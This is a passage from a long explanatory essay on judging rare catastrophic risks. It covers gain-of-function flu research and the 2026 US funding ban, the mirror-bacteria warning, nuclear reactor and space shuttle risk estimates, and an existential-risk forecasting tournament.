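The most basic missing figure is the amount of work laboratories do with dangerous viruses at each containment level. Lipsitch and Inglesby had to use all 2,044 laboratory-years because the figure for level 3 alone was not public. Hours of work would be an even better measure because they would remove the uncertainty about people who have access but rarely use it.

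Better counts of infections would help too. Many laboratories do not routinely test workers' blood for signs of past infection, and reporting is patchy in most countries. Regular blood tests would reveal unnoticed infections, and their share of all infections would show how reliable quarantine and prompt treatment are.

Infection counts alone could never confirm an estimate as low as Fouchier's. Showing with 95% confidence that a ten-person laboratory has less than one infection in a million years would take three million laboratory-years without an infection. Near misses happen more often, so records of torn gloves, failed filters, mislabelled samples and exposures that staff reported late could test his factor of ten within a few years. These records cannot show how well a ferret-adapted virus would spread among people, and nobody can ethically test that.

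The government's own assessment faced the same shortage of data. NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits, and the advisory board discussed the final report in January 2016. A letter to the board in NIH's *Compiled Written Public Comments* (2016) said that a highly transmissible new flu virus would spread around the world within months. Gryphon mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because it judged the data on human error too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections. This comparison can show which experiments add the most danger, but not whether the total danger is acceptable.

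### From a pause to a ban

In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for that share in December 2017, and NIH lifted the funding pause. Before funding a project likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, the department had to review whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. It later approved bird flu projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without announcing the decisions, which became public when *Science* reported them in 2019.

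A broader policy, issued in May 2024, combined these reviews with the rules on dual-use research. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. In May and June, NIH issued instructions for ending or suspending such projects, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

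The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and came more than ten months late. It states that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks and nobody should do the research anywhere. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy bans federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work is intended to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing certain outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and the consequences for society could be significant. Borderline projects can still get funding after a risk-benefit analysis and independent review. Institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years.

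The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such experiments, reads the ban as covering work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the creation of mirror organisms. In *Headwinds and harm*, he challenges defenders to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. The American Society for Microbiology, by contrast, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training, because prohibiting research to detect and treat disease is also risky (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

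As of early October 2026, the policy is not yet fully in effect. Agencies have 120 days to write their guidance, and CIDRAP reports a planned start in mid-November. The ban largely excludes privately funded research, though a working group will consider extending controls to it.

A ban avoids calculating a probability in the clearest cases, but the old dispute will return in borderline ones. Reviewers who think like Fouchier could read "substantial risk" very differently from those who think like Lipsitch. Partly for this reason, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria. Definitions would make decisions more consistent, but they can't supply the missing data on accidents.

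### COVID-19 and trust in expert assurances

Nobody has established whether the virus that causes COVID-19 reached people from animals or through research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known outbreak occurred. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. That June, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information the group had requested.

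The dispute has hurt trust partly because some experts sounded certain too early. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning suggestions of an unnatural origin as conspiracy theories. The statement did not disclose that its organiser led a group that had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. Readers who learned this later had good reason to discount similar assurances, including sound ones, although his stake doesn't show that he was wrong about the virus. Officials who present a laboratory leak as proven are also claiming certainty too early.

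The uncertainty about COVID-19's origin also weakens one of the main arguments for the safety of flu research. Fouchier pointed out that more than a century of work on influenza had produced no recorded release. Some scientists suspect that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial caused the flu epidemic of 1977, and he replied that we don't know what happened. But if investigators can't determine the source of a pandemic after years of worldwide attention, a release could have gone unrecorded, even if COVID-19 came from an animal.

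## Why do scientists want to stop mirror bacteria before anyone can make them?

Mirror bacteria do not exist, unlike the bird flu viruses in the last dispute, which were already in laboratory freezers. Most specialists think it will take at least ten years to make one. Even so, 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to build such an organism themselves, warned in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should try. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that they could not rule out deadly infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

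### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like a left and a right hand, don't match however you turn them. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed.

On its own, a mirror bacterium would work as well as the natural one it copied. The danger comes from its contact with other life, because biological molecules recognise each other by shape, and mirror shapes can fail to fit, as a right-handed glove doesn't fit a left hand. Immune cells detect natural bacteria with receptors that fit their molecules, but those receptors may not fit the mirror versions. Experiments have also shown that mirror proteins resist being cut into fragments, which the body needs to do to produce many antibodies.

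Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would survive and multiply in the body, even without the adaptations that ordinary germs use to cause disease. In the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*, Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist and one of the 38, bases part of the case on known immune deficiencies. People born without one part of their immune defences can become seriously ill from bacteria that rarely harm anyone else, and a mirror bacterium might evade several parts at once.

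Outside the body, viruses called phages kill huge numbers of bacteria. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another of the 38, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was completely certain normal phages could not infect mirror bacteria. The *Science* article says only that mirror bacteria "may" also resist many predators and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes make. If they did, they could spread like an invasive species.

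Physicists could point to cosmic rays that had already produced collisions like those in a collider, but biologists have no similar evidence about mirror bacteria. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so we can't infer from the apparent absence of mirror bacteria in nature whether they would thrive.

### How supporters changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Northern Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The bacteria might manufacture long-lasting drugs and help explain the origin of life.

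That year the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project led by Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, the team would also assess the risks of mirror life. But the award summary (NSF, 2019) presented the ability to "safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" as a hoped-for result, and Glass remembers no immunologist or infectious disease specialist at the workshop.

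The idea of this danger dates back to at least 1992, when a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), said that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told Ornes that the argument used to seem almost entirely theoretical.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took it up again after 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been studying catastrophic biological risks. In February 2022 he described his worry to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not find a mistake, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who couldn't find one either. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

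Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first objected that the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps of the immune response, because a body that fails to detect an infection may not start a proper response. The group became persuaded by putting together facts that specialists had known separately, rather than by any single experiment. Chemists had not realised how far biologists had got towards building cells, biologists had not followed the chemists' progress with large mirror molecules, and neither knew much about immunity.

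Devaraj, Isaacs and Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant, all signed the warning. Their change of mind carries weight because it went against their interests. But experts who examined the case and remained unconvinced had no reason to sign, so we can't tell from the 38 signatures what share were persuaded. A foundation that looks for catastrophic risks is also more likely than others to find one that isn't real.

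Along with the article, the group released a 299-page technical report and asked for arguments and evidence it had not considered. It argued that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one, as some versions of the precautionary principle do.

That burden is hard to meet because the most direct test would be to make the organism. Researchers can more safely test parts of the argument by exposing immune cells or animals to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

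### Would they find enough to eat?

Mirror bacteria could not use much of the food that natural bacteria live on, because that food has the wrong handedness. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that this would leave them at a severe disadvantage against natural competitors. According to Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?*, modelling reported in May 2026 also suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, a summary of *New Scientist*'s report, says other researchers think the work may underestimate the danger.

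One reply is that some nutrients have no handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* gives fatty acids and some fermentation products as examples, and says experts expect there to be enough of them. Adamala and colleagues add that common gut bacteria grow well in the laboratory on food without handed molecules.

They also argue that a poor competitor can still spread if little kills it. Suppose a natural population of 1,000 bacteria gains and loses 100 cells a day, so its size stays constant. A mirror population of the same size might produce only 50 new cells a day because it finds less food. If phages and predators mostly left it alone and only 30 cells died each day, it would grow by 2% a day and double in about five weeks. If food were so scarce that it produced only 20 new cells a day while 30 still died, it would die out. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the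 real ones.

The modelling is therefore a serious reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would take over whole ecosystems. It is less reassuring about infection, because the immune system normally does more than competition for food to keep bacteria out of an animal's tissues. Kay's laboratory at the University of Utah accepts that mirror bacteria might well struggle to find enough food, but warns against underestimating evolution.

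### Would they cause disease?

Handedness might also protect people. Some germs cause disease by locking onto molecules in the body or invading cells, and mirror versions might be unable to do either. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts on this question. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's notes of the meeting, says that nobody knows whether evading the immune system would make up for this reduced ability to cause disease. It adds that mirror bacteria might harm a host as a cancer does, by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space, and that even a little growth could be harmful.

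Some critics doubt that the immune system would be so helpless. Ornes reports their argument that certain sugars, including some on germs, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both. Material from a workshop at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cites evidence that some antibodies bind more readily to right-handed amino acids. It also notes that nobody has tested whether the body would make antibodies that recognise a mirror cell. Even if it did, they might come too late, which was Hand's worry. Safe experiments could do a lot to settle this part of the dispute.

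### Was the alarm too early?

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Ellington ranked them about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity and has criticised the warning as premature.

Estimates of how long it will be before anyone can make mirror bacteria vary widely. Adamala and colleagues wrote "at least a decade", while there was some consensus at the British meeting that it would take at least decades. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives 10 to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars.

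If mirror bacteria are still a long way off, that is a good reason not to spend heavily on defences now, but it is a weak argument against agreeing not to build them. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that there may be few reliable warning signs and that, by the time an experiment first succeeds, it might be too late to contain the organism. Doctors might be able to treat some patients with existing antibiotics that work regardless of handedness, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. Built-in safety switches would not solve the problem, because someone could remove them.

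### Broad agreement on the organism

Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reports that nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025 in response to the warning. A conference in Manchester followed in September, and the organisers planned another in Singapore for September 2026. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to them.

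In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* described catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few. In March, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for clear "red lines" and suggested a dedicated global forum to define them. In July, Kalra and colleagues advised the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspected another country of trying. They also want the United States to work openly with China, because secrecy or a bloc of allies could start a race to make mirror life.

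These documents show how widely the warning has been accepted, but they add little evidence that it is right. The WHO text follows the *Science* article closely, sometimes word for word, and the RAND team took the scientists' assessment as its starting point.

Participants at a National Academies workshop in September 2025 tested the case more directly, although a fund set up to address the risk had requested the workshop and several of the warning's authors took part. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' account, lists participants' main points without claiming a consensus. One point was that significant evidence for judging the threat is lacking. Participants also asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature at all, and how fast the immune system would respond.

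People who disagree about the danger can still agree not to build mirror bacteria. Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance that making them would kill everyone is only one in 100,000. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80,000 lives. The main practical benefit would be a cheaper way to produce mirror molecules, which chemists may learn to make in quantity without the bacteria. At a conference held fifty years after Asilomar, nobody argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to a *Science* report quoted in slides on the National Academies website.

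### Where should the research stop?

There is no such agreement about earlier research. Mirror molecules could make durable medicines, and long strands of mirror DNA might store data. The WHO says such molecules are "not a focus of concern". Adamala and colleagues wanted no new limits on most of this work, but they did want to stop anyone from making complete sets of mirror genes or proteins.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. Adamala would stop before making one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks a mirror organism would still be a long way off, and he wants mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can. He has a professional stake in the answer, but many patients might also benefit from the drugs.

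Although Ellington is one of the warning's best-known critics, he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to the workshop's proceedings. Other participants thought that significant technical hurdles might remain after one was made, and one participant thought it was too early to choose any safety measures. The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA, which would allow short strands for medicines but could hamper work on data storage.

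### Why restraint came easily

A ban on mirror bacteria took no product off the market and ended few projects, because nobody was close to making them. The field was also small. Adamala said that virtually everyone interested in building mirror cells had agreed not to, and BBC Science Focus reports no known group working on them. By contrast, the biologists at Asilomar wanted to return to a technique that many laboratories could already use, and Fouchier and Kawaoka had results to defend.

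The modest expected benefit of mirror bacteria also helped the case for stopping, though the size of that benefit depends on progress in chemistry. According to the British notes, a key reason for wanting a mirror organism is that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules on a large scale. Warnings from insiders such as Adamala and Glass were harder to dismiss than warnings from outsiders would have been, because these two understood the science and were giving up work they had wanted to do.

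Restraint may not last if mirror bacteria become cheap to make. The UN advisers expect falling costs to let a wider range of people try. Kalra and colleagues warn that some people may reject the evidence of danger, trust their own safeguards or want a weapon. Refusing grants would not stop a wealthy private laboratory or a secret state programme, and treaties take years to negotiate. The mirror ribosome may test restraint sooner and more severely, because some scientists want one for reasons unrelated to creating mirror life.

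## How accurate are experts' estimates of rare disasters?

The warning about mirror bacteria can't yet be checked against experience, but engineers have estimated the chance of rare disasters in nuclear reactors and spacecraft for half a century, and enough of these machines have failed for us to compare the estimates with events. One calculation for American reactors was roughly right about how often cores melt, though it was less precise than claimed. NASA managers' figure for the space shuttle was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. There is no such record for human extinction, and the researchers who ran a large forecasting tournament on it have not found a substitute.

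### Calculating an accident that has never happened

If the core of a nuclear reactor overheats, its fuel can melt and release radioactivity. By 1975 American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years without a meltdown. Under the usual rule for events that have never happened, this record showed only that the yearly risk per reactor was below about three in 200. To estimate the risk more precisely, engineers had to calculate it from the failures of smaller parts, which happen often enough to count.

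The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of about 60 people, and the study took three years and cost about four million dollars. The team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

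A two-step event tree with invented numbers shows how the calculation works.

1. A cooling pipe breaks. This happens once in 1,000 years.
2. The emergency cooling fails. It has two pumps, and either one is enough. Each pump fails one time in 100, so if the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000.

The yearly chance of a meltdown is then 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million.

But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that stops both pumps, such as the loss of a shared power supply, both pumps would fail about one time in 1,000, and the chance of a meltdown would rise to about one in a million a year. Adding a third pump on the same supply would make the first estimate a hundred times lower but would hardly change the second. Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures can therefore greatly understate the risk if the calculation misses a shared cause.

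Rasmussen's team knew about shared causes but handled them badly. In 1977 the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, singled out a calculation about control rods, which slide into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the three were independent, they would all fail one time in 10¹². If one failure in a hundred affected all three, they would all fail one time in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures:

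√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure depended on assuming away the problem the team was trying to measure, and averaging it in made the result a thousand times smaller than the higher figure. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the team's answer.

Lewis and colleagues preferred an estimate based on a real failure. During a test at a German reactor of American design, operators found that the emergency shutdown system did not work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was about (1/659) × (2/52), or six in 100,000. This was four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

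### What happened to the reactors

WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty range was too narrow. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made one kind of meltdown ten times less likely, and many other reactors lacked it. The team had also dropped some uncertainties partway through the calculation. Other choices probably exaggerated the danger, since nobody knew how to quantify operators' ability to improvise during an accident. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty was understated.

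Science Applications' *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error ranges too small by a factor of 13, so the two reviews agreed that the study understated its uncertainty. In a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the commission said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

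That statement came in January 1979. In March, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. The table compares these accidents with rounded totals of operating experience since 1975. WASH-1400 covered light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow its neutrons.

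| Reactors counted | Reactor-years, roughly | Accidents | Cores melted | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors | 20,000 | 3 | 5 | 1 in 6,700 (accidents) or 1 in 4,000 (cores) |
| Light-water reactors worldwide | 16,000 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 4,000 |
| American reactors | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |

People disagree about which row to use. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no American utility would have been allowed to build, so it is a poor test of an American study. Someone who counts any melting of fuel would add the French gas-cooled reactor at Saint-Laurent, where some melted in 1980. Defenders of nuclear power point out that regulators tightened the rules after Three Mile Island, so an average over fifty years may overstate the risk today. That is reasonable, but people could have made the same argument in 2010, the year before the Fukushima meltdowns.

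Every rate in the table is higher than Rasmussen's central estimate of one in 20,000, but the evidence against that estimate is weak. If it were right, there would have been about a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 American reactor-years, and an 8% chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. The true rate was probably a few times higher than his estimate, which would put it near the top of his range. If meltdowns were instead 12 times rarer than he thought, the chance of at least one in the United States would have been only about 2%.

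The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, had doubted that such methods could show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience, which in 1978 was about one in a hundred a year. The calculated risk was far below that limit and within a factor of about five of the later record, which is impressive. But von Hippel was right to doubt that the method could justify high confidence, because nobody could have known in 1978 that the errors would roughly cancel.

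The study was also useful for ranking dangers. It found that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human errors contributed a lot to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the commission was not giving these enough attention. Six months later at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open after an unplanned shutdown, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

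The Fukushima disaster had a shared cause. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. If each reactor had an independent one in 4,000 chance of melting down in a given year, the chance of three particular reactors melting down in the same year would be one in 64 billion. Lewis and colleagues had been unconvinced by WASH-1400's claim that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk.

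The study's figures for the very worst accidents look much less reliable. Rasmussen's team predicted that property damage outside the plant could reach at most about 14 billion dollars, or roughly 60 billion in 2016 prices, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor per year. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen. About 13.5 trillion yen of this, well over 100 billion dollars, was for compensation and cleaning up land outside the plant. The comparison is imperfect because Fukushima involved three reactors and the two dollar figures don't cover exactly the same costs. Still, at one in a billion per reactor-year, damage on that scale had about a one in 50,000 chance of happening anywhere in the world since 1975.

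### The space shuttle

Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. He wrote in his appendix to the commission's report that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

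The engineers had better reasons for their estimate. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. He could find no comparable evidence for the managers' number.

The managers had also misread their near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights, in one case a third of the way through. Because the seal had held, they described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so the erosion was a sign of a problem nobody understood. On *Challenger* a seal failed completely. In 2003 NASA lost *Columbia* after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Managers had come to accept foam strikes because earlier shuttles had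 survived them.

Space shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, a rate of one in 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimated rate and 39% at the engineers'. Two losses are too few to determine the true rate precisely (the 95% range is about one in 550 to one in 19 per flight), but they are easily enough to rule out the managers' estimate.

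Averaging over all flights hides how the risk changed. In 2011 NASA analysts led by Teri Hamlin applied a modern risk assessment to the shuttle's history. They put the risk of disaster at around one in ten for the earliest flights and one in 90 at the end of the programme, and found little improvement before *Challenger*. If the risk had been one in ten on each of the first 24 flights, the chance of all 24 returning safely, as they did, would have been only 8%. So either NASA was very lucky or the revised estimate is somewhat too high. The analysts knew which parts had caused the two disasters, which makes it easier to give those parts a high chance of failing.

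NASA's managers needed frequent launches to justify the programme, which may explain some of their optimism. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* cites a business study in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs gave their own company at least a 70% chance of success, although only about a third of new businesses survive. But people can be overconfident even when they have no stake in the outcome.

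### Error ranges in physics

Physicists have a strong incentive to state their uncertainty honestly, because other laboratories will repeat an important measurement. In their 1986 study, *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values of quantities such as the speed of light with more accurate later values. The later values fell outside the physicists' original error ranges much more often than they should have.

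In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. He thought the value had finally settled, but the modern value is 299,792, so he was off by 16, four times his stated error.

The trouble comes mostly from systematic errors. When readings scatter at random, a physicist can calculate the size of the scatter. But a badly calibrated instrument or a wrong assumption shifts every reading in the same direction, so repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the error. Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron was too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Other physicists used his value to calculate other constants, so those were wrong too. Results that look independent can share an error in this way, just as reactor pumps on one power supply can all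 fail at once.

Henrion and Fischhoff's evidence applies only indirectly to disasters, since misjudging the risk of a meltdown is not much like getting the fifth digit of the speed of light wrong. But the physicists underestimated their errors even though they were measuring things that exist, with good instruments and rivals ready to correct them. People who estimate the risk of an event that has never happened have fewer ways to discover a mistake. Their estimates can differ by a factor of about 40 million, as the two for bird flu laboratories did.

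### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters can at least compare their reasons. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts) and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, first within their own group and later in mixed teams. They wrote down their reasons, replied to one another and could change their forecasts throughout. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for good forecasts.

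According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table shows the median estimates for extinction by cause. The experts' figure for AI comes from the explainer *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

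| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups differed most on AI in percentage points, but the largest ratio between their estimates was for engineered pathogens, where the experts' figure was a hundred times higher. But the organisers asked about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, and just 14 specialists in biological risk answered the first survey and seven the second. With so few respondents, the median could easily have been different.

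The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The remaining experts may have been more worried than their colleagues, since someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched has less reason to spend months arguing about it.

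Estimates also depend on the format of the answer. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand, and nobody had tested the participants with both formats.

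### Why did so few people change their minds?

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially moved the other in four months of discussion. People who weigh evidence neutrally, trust each other's honesty and share their information should move closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. The same people also overestimated how worried others were.

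The deadlock may have come partly from the tournament's format, and more people might have changed their minds in a better discussion. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. We can't tell from the tournament how much of the deadlock came from stubbornness and how much from the format.

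Participants who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear war. These dangers have little in common technically, so some of the disagreement probably came from different general views of how fragile the world is. Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks than the rest. This skill may be a sign of good judgement, but it is also easier to predict other people's answers when your own are typical.

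### The first check on accuracy

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

AI progressed faster than either superforecasters or experts expected, but the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but there the experts were further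 off. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This reflects less badly on the forecasters than it may seem, because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But we can learn little about catastrophes from such questions, since a rule that always predicts no change would be right about extinction every year until extinction happened.

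The organisers wanted to know whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. They found no correlation, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the least accurate quarter in their views on extinction. The accuracy scores are noisy because they are based on only 38 questions, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship.

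### Why short-range accuracy says so little

People can learn to estimate probabilities accurately. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that racetrack odds match the results remarkably well over many races. But gamblers see the result within minutes and then bet again. The group thought expert judgement was most likely to go badly wrong when there was no experience to draw on, such as when estimating the chance that the steel vessel holding a reactor's core will burst.

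Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe extinction as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. If the risk is the same every year, the experts' forecast of a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 implies about 0.6% by 2030, and the superforecasters' 1% implies about 0.1%. Survival until 2030 would therefore support the lower forecast by a ratio of only 0.999 to 0.994, or about 1.005 to one. Humanity would most likely survive until 2100 under either forecast, and even that would support the lower one by only 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to one.

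Hundreds of nuclear reactors have run for a combined twenty thousand years, which can be enough to reveal that an accident estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. Estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is only one humanity.

Forecasters' short-range records could still help show which side is right if the two sides had made different short-range predictions. But in the tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so the results can do little to favour either group. The surprise about AI progress is more relevant, because people who expected slow progress had one less reason to worry. They should probably revise their views of how soon powerful systems will arrive, though a mathematics medal doesn't show whether such systems would kill everyone.

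### Methods that have been shown to help

The simplest way to improve forecasts is to combine them. In the tournament, the median of all participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts cancels out mistakes in opposite directions but doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares, so the median was still wrong about the speed of AI progress.

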